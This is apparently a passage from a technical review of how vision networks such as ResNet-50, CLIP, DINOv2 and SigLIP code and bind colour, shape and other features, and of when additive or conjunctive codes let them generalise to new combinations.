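The model can also fail by relying on a shortcut. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested this with a task where the context determines which of two features decides the category. Each feature has six values, three for each category. In the hardest version, training omits all nine pairs of values in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. A model that relied on the context alone would then get two thirds of the training examples right but every omitted pair wrong.

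Each model classified either all or none of the omitted pairs correctly. The successful models coded pairs of features strongly relative to single features. This helped because the correct rule depends on pairing the context with the relevant feature, and training included all of those pairings. Coding the complete combination of context and both features did not help with new examples. Whether conjunctive coding impairs generalisation therefore depends on which features it joins. In random networks, the code for the complete combination grows with depth, and an infinitely deep random ReLU network codes only that combination, so it acts as a look-up table.

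### How well the theory fits trained networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions on networks trained in full, with inputs made of two or three images. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST for convolutional networks, and photographs from CIFAR-10 for residual networks and for vision transformers, which are built around self-attention. Each image class stood for one feature value, and the networks had to perform the addition task or the context task.

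On the addition task, the predictions for new pairs rose almost linearly with the correct sums but were too small, as would happen with a memorisation leak. Placing the digits further apart made the convolutional networks' code less conjunctive and reduced the error. Training on more pairs also reduced the error, while adding fully connected layers increased it. On the context task, all three kinds of network did worse than chance in the hardest version and better than chance in the two easier ones. An additive formula explained over 95 per cent of the variance in most of the convolutional networks' outputs on this task, but only after Lippl and Stachenfeld averaged over the different images of each combination.

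The theory predicted the direction of these effects better than their size. It assumes fixed hidden layers, but training substantially changed the convolutional networks' internal similarities, and the amount by which their sums fell short did not match the formula. The theory did less well on networks designed to code the position and shape of simple figures separately. Their average behaviour was roughly additive, but s did not predict their errors. The main image tests combined the identities of separate images, each in its own channels, and did not test the colour and shape of a single object, which are multiplied together in the pixels.

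Networks with learned hidden layers can go beyond the theory's limits. In one task, six items belong to two hidden groups, and the network has to decide whether two items are in the same group. If it has learned that A matches B and B matches C, it should infer that A matches C. The task has the structure of an exclusive-or. Models with fixed layers failed on new pairs, but ReLU networks that started from very small weights succeeded. Their hidden units learned identical weights for all the items in a group, so a unit that detected A with B also detected A with C.

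Those units are conjunctive, but they extend to new pairs because they join groups instead of individual items. Convolutional networks given pairs of digits could also learn the task. They did not generalise at all when the digits overlapped completely, but generalised better as the distance between the digits increased.

### More images or more combinations?

Uselis and colleagues tested combinations of features within single objects, including the colour and shape of abstract figures and the colour and identity of digits. Each of the two features has n values, and each value appears in training with k values of the other. The training combinations form a diagonal band of nk cells in a grid of all possible combinations. With n = 10 and k = 3, the network trains on 30 combinations and is tested on the other 70. Each cell contains many images that differ in other ways, such as position or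 background.

ResNet-50 networks were trained from scratch to name both features. With three values per feature and two training combinations per value, accuracy was near 100 per cent on the trained combinations. On unseen combinations, accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78 per cent. In each data set, though, accuracy on one feature fell by only 3 to 17 per cent. A network with a simplicity bias would show this pattern if it recognised the easier feature directly and used it as a clue to the harder one.

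To separate the amount of data from its diversity, Uselis and colleagues first kept the combinations the same and added more images of each. With four times as many images, accuracy was still 60 to 80 per cent lower on new combinations. However, this test used k = 1, so each colour always came with the same shape. The network could not learn from the labels which of the two was the colour, and more images could not have helped. A fairer test, which used photographs of physical objects with k = 2, also found no improvement from additional images.

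Training on more diverse combinations greatly improved accuracy on new ones. On coloured digits with ten values for each feature, a network trained on four combinations per value reached 66.0 per cent accuracy on new combinations, and one trained on eight reached 95.1 per cent, though both had 60,000 training images. Increasing the number of values also helped. Uselis and colleagues used the test results to choose the best stage of training, so the reported accuracies are somewhat inflated. The failures are more convincing because they occurred despite this advantage.

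They then examined whether the networks' responses were additive. A layer is linearly factored if its list of responses to each combination is the sum of one list for the colour and another for the shape. They measured this by R², the proportion of the variance in the responses that such sums explain, and found roughly three stages:

| Share of combinations in training | Features in the layer | Accuracy on new combinations |
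|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Hard to decode | At chance |
| About 25–75% | Fully decodable, becoming additive | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | Additive, with R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most data sets |

In the highest range, the directions for the two features were also nearly perpendicular. This correlation may not be causal, because training on more combinations could improve both the layer and its readout. Additive structure should still help, because Uselis and colleagues prove that if a layer is perfectly additive and its lists for different values are sufficiently independent, a linear classifier can learn to recognise all the others from two combinations per value.

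The argument repeats the additive step from the fourth-cell example. With three colours and three shapes, suppose training includes colour 1 with shape 2, colour 2 with shape 2, and colour 2 with shape 3. The list for colour 1 with shape 3 is then the first combination's list minus the second's plus the third's. The 2n training combinations give 2n − 1 independent equations, not the 2n given in the published proof, because adding the equations around the band with alternating signs gives zero. The result still holds because the missing equation would only fix how to divide a constant between colour and shape, and that constant cancels in their sum.

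Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, report that simply increasing data and model size does lead to generalisation. The disagreement with Uselis and colleagues may be smaller than it sounds, because their negative result concerns only more images of the same combinations, while "more data" can also mean more combinations. Redhardt and colleagues also found that when networks generalise, a linear classifier can decode the parts of a task from their hidden responses. The reverse does not hold, because the networks in the middle row of the table had fully decodable features and still made many errors on new combinations.

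Pretraining helped but did not remove the need for diverse combinations. Uselis and colleagues took networks already trained on large image collections, left them unchanged, and trained small classifiers on their outputs. The table gives the average accuracy for the shape and colour of abstract figures, with 14 possible shapes and 14 possible colours. DINO trains networks on images without labels, and CLIP trains them to match images with captions.

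| Pretrained network | Linear, 25% of combinations | Nonlinear, 25% | Linear, 93% | Nonlinear, 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 59% | 55% | 79% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 60% | 67% | 80% | 92% |
| Large vision transformer, DINO | 68% | 70% | 86% | 95% |
| Large vision transformer, CLIP | 61% | 64% | 76% | 84% |

Guessing would give about 7 per cent. A stricter test assumed a perfectly additive code and used two combinations per value. In that test, the best network exceeded 90 per cent on at least one feature in every data set but never reached the perfect score that the proof predicts. CLIP did best on colour and a later version of DINO did best on shape.

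In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) go further and argue that additive, perpendicular codes are necessary under standard training. They again found this structure only partly present in CLIP, DINO and the similar model SigLIP, and networks with more of it generalised better. Their claim concerns recognising familiar parts in new contexts, so it does not obviously conflict with the results from the networks that matched items by group, which had to judge a relation between two items.

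### Can a layer be interactive and still generalise?

These results seem to conflict with Taylor and Xu's finding that later layers code colour and form more interactively. They found this in networks including a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, yet a linear classifier on the same kind of network identified features in new combinations far better than chance.

Part of the explanation is that the two measures compare the interaction with different amounts of variance. Suppose form accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in a layer, colour for 10 and their interaction for 10. Form and colour added together explain 90 per cent of the variance, which would place the layer in Uselis and colleagues' most additive group. Taylor and Xu compared the colours of one object at a time, which removes the contribution of form. Half of the remaining variance is interaction, so the same layer would look strongly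 interactive by their measure.

The tasks also differed. Uselis and colleagues trained their networks to name both features, which a linear readout can do easily from an additive code. Taylor and Xu's networks were trained to name objects, and that objective did not reward keeping colour readable across forms.

Even a fully conjunctive layer can support either outcome, depending on the readout's training. In the layer of four AND-like units from the section on tuning, a readout trained on all four combinations can identify red by adding two of the units. If training leaves out red circles, the weight of their unit stays at zero, and the readout fails to identify the first red circle it receives as red. This is one way a network can fail on new combinations even though a classifier trained on every combination can fully decode the features.

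Conjunctions can therefore hurt generalisation, but only under some conditions. A network needs conjunctions of edges and positions to recognise a shape at all. Combining shape with colour causes problems when the network must identify either one in an unfamiliar pairing and its readout has learned to rely on the joint code. Results from the pretrained networks suggest that some nonlinear structure even helps, since nonlinear classifiers usually beat linear ones on new combinations.

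An experimenter could test which code a trained network uses by intervening in one layer. They would average the layer's responses to each combination of colour and shape, split these averages into an additive part and an interaction, then subtract the interaction from the response to every image and let the later layers run unchanged. If accuracy improves on new combinations and stays the same on trained ones, the interaction carried memorised information that interfered with new combinations. If accuracy falls on trained combinations, the later layers depend on the interaction. If nothing changes, the later layers don't use the interaction, however much of the variance it explains. Removing the additive part instead would test whether the interaction alone is enough for trained combinations. None of these studies reports such an intervention on colour and shape.

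## Do findings from simple stimuli hold for natural images and larger models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from coloured shapes, drawn curves or short lists of numbers. Three separate gaps lie between such experiments and the vision models that people now use on photographs:

- Researchers often show simple images to a network trained on photographs, as Taylor and Xu did with coloured objects. The responses may be a poor guide to what the network does with photographs.
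- Some networks see only simple images during training, like those that Lampinen's group taught to name the colour, shape and texture of synthetic objects. They may learn different features from networks trained on photographs.
- Most of the networks are convolutional, and some designs are over a decade old. Many current vision models are larger and use a different architecture, the transformer.

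An experiment can close one of these gaps and leave the others open. For example, testing AlexNet with photographs shows nothing about transformers.

### Simple test images: blur in AlexNet

In *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, Entezari and Bair (2019) tested the same AlexNet units with simple shapes and then with photographs. They showed each of the 362 rotated shapes that Pospisil and colleagues had used at seven levels of blur. Their strict criterion counted a unit as blur-selective if it responded most strongly at an intermediate blur level and its average response there exceeded every response to the sharpest and the blurriest shapes. A looser criterion compared only the averages.

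Of the 256 channels in the second layer, seven met the strict criterion and 28 met the lax one. Entezari and Bair then searched about 36 million patches of photographs for the ten that excited each unit most and the ten that suppressed it most. The three units with the clearest preference for blurred shapes also preferred out-of-focus parts of photographs. In the last layer, 36 of the 1,000 category units met the strict criterion, including those for axolotls, Granny Smith apples and several furry animals. Entezari and Bair judged by eye that all 36 had preferences related to blur, but it is easy to find some connection with blur in categories this varied.

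The shapes worked much less well for finding units that respond to a boundary between a blurred region and a sharp one. Entezari and Bair inspected the preferred patches of all 256 units and classed 36 as mainly selective for such boundaries and another 16 as partly selective. They name only five boundary units among the 28 they found using the shapes.

These units resemble the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, and the simple model of those detectors explains why the test missed them. Blurring a whole shape makes both halves of a unit's window coarse, and leaving it sharp makes both fine. The model detector outputs 0 in either case, because it responds only when one half is fine and the other coarse. An experimenter has to vary the two halves independently to find this combination. The test also missed combinations involving colour, because its shapes were white. One unit was suppressed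 by every shape but responded strongly to photographs with a boundary between a bright greenish area and a dark reddish one.

The shapes also produced weaker responses, relative to photographs, in deeper layers. In the part of the second layer that is largely insensitive to colour, the average maximum response to shapes was over a third of that to photographs. In the last two layers, it was less than a tenth.

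Tests with photographs therefore confirmed several preferences found with simple shapes, but also showed that some units that hadn't responded to the shapes did have related preferences. Even when a unit responds to simple shapes, those responses can suggest the wrong feature. Using photographs, Pospisil and colleagues found that a unit that had appeared to prefer corners actually preferred oriented lines. Taylor and Xu found that colour coding depends increasingly on form, but they presented one object at a time in controlled colours, so their finding still needs a comparable test with natural scenes.

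### Training on photographs: simple and complex features in ResNet-50

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) examined whether a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs also learns simple features first and relies on them most. They represented its penultimate layer with 10,000 directions, about five times its number of units, so that features in superposition could each have their own direction.

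They measured a feature's complexity by how late in the network a linear probe could read it. A linear probe is a trained weighted sum of a layer's responses. If I_ℓ(z) is the information about feature z that the probe extracts from layer ℓ, and the network has n layers, the complexity is

K(z) = 1 − (1/n) Σ_ℓ I_ℓ(z).

Suppose we scale the information so that a perfect prediction counts as 1. In a four-layer network, a colour that the probe can read perfectly from every layer has a complexity of 0, while a feature that it can read only from the last layer has a complexity of 0.75.

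Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can exaggerate a feature's complexity if layers don't make the feature as easy as possible to read linearly. For example, a layer might code colour and shape additively, with "red circle" computed only at the next ReLU. A linear probe on that layer would recover only two thirds of the variance in "red circle" (an AND of colour and shape), although just one simple step remains.

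The simplest features included sky, grass, lines and blurred backgrounds. Whiskers, insect legs, ears and curves were among the most complex. The score measures when a particular direction in the penultimate layer becomes readable, so curves can score as complex even though InceptionV1 has curve detectors in fairly early layers.

To find when the network learned each feature, Fel and colleagues applied linear probes to the penultimate layer after each of 90 passes through the training images. Complex features tended to become readable later, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between complexity and learning time. Complexity therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in learning time.

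Simple and complex features also took different routes through the network's residual blocks. Fel and colleagues compared the final values of the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features with the activity in each block's shortcut and in its main branch, which does the new computation. After about the third block, the shortcut already held nearly all the information about the simple features, which they describe as "teleporting" the features to the end of the network. The complex features developed gradually through both branches. The result for simple features is not surprising, because the shortcut exists to carry information forward unchanged, but it shows that a late layer can contain a colour signal from near the start as well as newly built combinations.

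The preference for simple features developed during training. Fel and colleagues measured a feature's importance by its average contribution to the score for a class. After the first pass through the images, importance had no clear relation to complexity, but by the end of training simpler features contributed more. The most important 1 per cent of features also became simpler during training, while average complexity rose quickly and then levelled off. Part of this simplification may be an artefact, because at the start of training the early layers do not yet make features easy to read linearly.

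This confirms the general tendency towards simple features in one network trained on photographs. It doesn't show that simplicity is the cause, because colours and backgrounds may also be more common than whiskers or more useful for classification. Lampinen and colleagues avoided that problem by using synthetic images in which features varied independently. Fel and colleagues did not measure interaction terms, so it remains untested whether training on simple images makes units combine features more additively than training on photographs does.

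### Transformers and the neurons of CLIP

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In each block, self-attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from the others, and a small network then processes each token separately. Many models add a token that summarizes the whole image. The following studies use transformer versions of CLIP, DINO and SigLIP. These models differ from AlexNet in architecture, size, training images and training task, so any difference in results could have several causes.

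In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) looked for mixed features in individual neurons of CLIP. They made 500 images, each containing one to five objects, using six colours, five shapes and five positions. For each of 24,576 neurons, they counted how often each of these 16 features occurred in the 30 images that produced the strongest responses. They then selected neurons by entropy, which is low when a few features account for most of the count. Many of the selected neurons preferred several features. For example, one in the sixteenth block responded strongly to circles, squares and pink objects.

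Selecting neurons in this way favours those with mixed preferences. If all 30 images contain a single object and any feature a neuron ignores varies evenly, a neuron tuned to red alone has an entropy of about 2.2 (using natural logarithms), and one tuned to red circles about 1.6. The results show that mixed neurons exist in CLIP, as they do in InceptionV1. They don't show how common these neurons are, or whether a neuron that responds to circles and to pink simply adds the two responses.

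Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also report that pairs of features that share more neurons are slightly harder to tell apart in CLIP's output. They measure sharing by adding each neuron's preference for the first feature to its preference for the second. Two neurons that each respond half to red and half to squares therefore total 2, and so do one neuron for red alone and another for squares alone. Because shared and separate neurons get the same score, the weak correlation is little evidence that sharing causes CLIP's errors.

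They also illustrated one of those errors by giving CLIP an image of a red square and a green circle with the text "a green square" and tracing which parts of the image contributed to the match. Both objects contributed, since each had one of the two features.

### Why several objects are harder than one

In an image of one object, a unit can detect a red circle by adding the signals for red and circle and applying a threshold. In an image of several objects, the same unit also responds to a red square beside a green circle, which is an example of the binding problem.

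Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If a network represents the scene by adding a list of numbers for the duck, x, to one for the capybara, y, it gets the same total when the capybara is on the duck. It can avoid this by transforming each list according to the animal's place before adding them:

r = Ax + By,

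where the matrix A marks the upper animal and B the lower one. The code is still a sum, but each term now depends jointly on the animal and its place. A method that searches for feature directions might then list "duck above" and "duck below" as two separate features.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, put a number on how much a model represents about such pairings. Let F be the list of features present in a scene, O the list of objects present, and Z the model's representation. They define binding information as

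I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing the representation and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. To find how much of this goes beyond knowing the features, they subtract the information about the features, I(F; Z).

The main test used eight colours and eight shapes. Each image contained 18 different objects, drawn from the 36 combinations of six of those colours and six of those shapes. Knowing which colours and shapes are present therefore doesn't determine which 18 combinations occur. In the test set, the entropy of the object sets, H(O), was 39.9 bits and that of the feature sets, H(F), was 7.0 bits, so a perfect list of features leaves 32.9 bits unresolved, or about 8 billion possible sets of objects.

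### What a failed linear probe can miss

Huang and colleagues estimated H(O | Z) by training probes to predict which objects were present. A probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, cannot be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so this method can underestimate the information about the objects but not overestimate it. The estimate of information beyond the features has no such guarantee, because it depends on a second set of probes. The table gives the results for the large version of DINOv2.

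| Part of the model | Probe | Information about objects | Beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 bits | 0.3 bits |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 bits | 12.5 bits |
| Summary token | Deep network | 19.4 bits | 13.9 bits |
| All patch tokens | Attention | 36.8 bits | 31.0 bits |
| Maximum possible | | 39.9 bits | 32.9 bits |

The quadratic probe, which can use products of the summary token's values as well as the values themselves, recovered 12.5 bits of information about which features belong together, while the linear probe recovered almost none.

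For example, suppose a scene has two objects, one on the left and one on the right. One is red and the other green, and one is a circle and the other a square. A unit p outputs 1 if the red object is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and a unit q does the same for the circle. The scene contains a red circle exactly when p and q are equal. No weighted sum of p and q can separate the cases where they are equal from those where they differ, because this is the exclusive-or problem again. But the product pq is 1 when there is a red circle and −1 when there is not.

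Huang and colleagues found a similar structure in the summary token. They tested a quadratic probe that multiplied a weighted sum for colour by another for shape, reusing each sum for every object with that colour or shape. Its error was only 2.4 bits higher than the unrestricted quadratic probe's. This does not show that DINOv2 itself multiplies colour by shape, because in the example with p and q only the probe does so, while each unit combines a single feature with position.

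The attention probe could weight some patches more than others before combining them. When the object was present, the probe almost always gave the most weight to a patch showing it. The patch tokens thus preserved nearly all the pairings, while the summary token lost or obscured more than half of them. The order of AND and pooling matters in a convolutional network for the same reason.

Huang and colleagues repeated the measurement on photographs from the Visual Genome collection, this time combining the summary token with the average of the patch tokens. DINOv2 captured 42 to 47 per cent of the information beyond features, compared with 42 per cent for coloured shapes and 61 per cent for computer-generated scenes of solid objects. The totals for photographs depend on assumptions about which objects occur together, so the exact percentages are less reliable, but they give no sign that binding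 information disappears in natural images.

### Crowded shapes and photographs

In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) tested more directly whether averaging the patches hides information. Each image contained one small target, a circle or an upright triangle in one of three colours, among 10 to 50 other objects, some of which had a target colour or a target shape but never both. The researchers left SigLIP unchanged and trained small classifiers to name the target's colour and shape from four readouts: the model's own summary, the average of all 729 patch tokens, a "foveated" average that learned which patches to emphasise, and an average of only the patches known to show the target.

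A classifier could score well by estimating the total amount of each colour and shape without finding the target. To prevent this, Michalkiewicz and colleagues also made versions of each image in which the target and another object swapped colours or shapes. The totals stayed the same, and the classifier had to be right about both versions. The table also includes a test on photographs from the GQA collection. Each pair of questions was about the colours of two objects of the same kind in one image, such as the upper and the lower animal, and both answers had to be right.

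| Readout from SigLIP | Both right, coloured shapes | Both right, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2.8% | 1% |
| Question without image | – | 2.3% |
| Model's summary | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Average of all patches | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Foveated average | 93.5% | 17.0% |
| Known target region | 99.3% | 33.0% |

When the target appeared alone, all four readouts were almost perfect, so SigLIP clearly represents the colours and shapes. When there are many other objects, averaging the tokens dilutes the target. If changing the target affects 4 of the 729 tokens, the average moves by only 4/729, or about 0.5 per cent, of the typical change in those tokens. Changes in the other objects move the average much more.

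The foveated readout can succeed even if the tokens do not contain a conjunction. It scores each token with a weighted sum, then applies an exponential function to turn the scores into weights. If each object has one token, and the target colour and target shape each add 5 to a token's score, the target scores 10 and an object with only one of the two features scores 5. With 25 such objects present, the target receives about 86 per cent of the total weight. An additive code followed by a steep nonlinearity is therefore enough to select the conjunction, just as a sum followed by a threshold can act as an AND.

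The main conclusion also holds for photographs. The foveated readout was about four times as accurate as the summary or the plain average, and the ordering was the same for CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2. Scores were much lower than for coloured shapes, and they are harder to interpret because many real objects have several colours and the labels contain errors. Even a readout given the target's location answered both questions correctly only a third of the time.

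Other researchers have asked whether transformers represent which patches belong to the same object. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that a probe can read this from several pretrained models, especially DINOv2, but does not establish that the models use the information in later tasks. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that in photographs this signal depends strongly on the distance between patches. In DINOv3, the probability that the probe linked two patches of the same object fell from 0.74 for near neighbours to between about 0.5 and 0.6 for those more than 15 patches apart. Singal acknowledges that some decline is expected because nearby patches tend to look alike. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating patches from different objects when the objects were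 of the same class, such as two dogs, which suggests that it relied partly on class.

CLIP showed a similar decline with distance. In MAE, a transformer of similar size that learns to fill in hidden parts of images, the signal was close to chance. The transformer architecture alone therefore does not seem to guarantee the signal. However, Singal tested only one layer and one type of probe in MAE, and the information could be present in another form.

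### Adding objects and multiplying their features

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) ran the closest test of addition and multiplication in current models. They represented each object by its average contribution to CLIP's output for a whole image, then added two objects' contributions to predict the output for a scene containing both. Across three sets of generated images, these sums explained 75 to 84 per cent of the variance. Subtracting one object's contribution and adding another's also changed the output much as replacing the object would. The first section's assumption that the response to two objects is the sum of the responses to each is therefore a fair approximation for CLIP.

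If each object's contribution were itself just a sum of colour and shape, swapping the colours of two objects would leave the total unchanged. Probes on CLIP's image output can tell such scenes apart, so the contributions must include an interaction between colour and shape. Uselis and colleagues found that this interaction followed no simple rule. A small network could not learn to predict an object's contribution from its colour and shape, which suggests that CLIP has largely memorised the combinations. They argue that CLIP struggles to match an image of a new combination with its caption because the image and text halves of the model share no rule for building it.

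They then trained transformers from scratch on synthetic scenes. When the training set contained enough combinations of features, these models also recognised objects with new combinations, and did so by multiplying features. This need for enough combinations agrees with the earlier evidence on diversity. However, these transformers saw only synthetic images, so it remains open whether the result holds for transformers trained on natural images.

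The studies of transformers confirm that individual units mix features and that combining features locally preserves pairings that averaging over the image obscures. None contradicts the basic arithmetic of adding, multiplying and thresholding. Taylor and Xu's main result remains untested in transformers, because none of these studies followed the interaction between colour and form from the first layer to the last.
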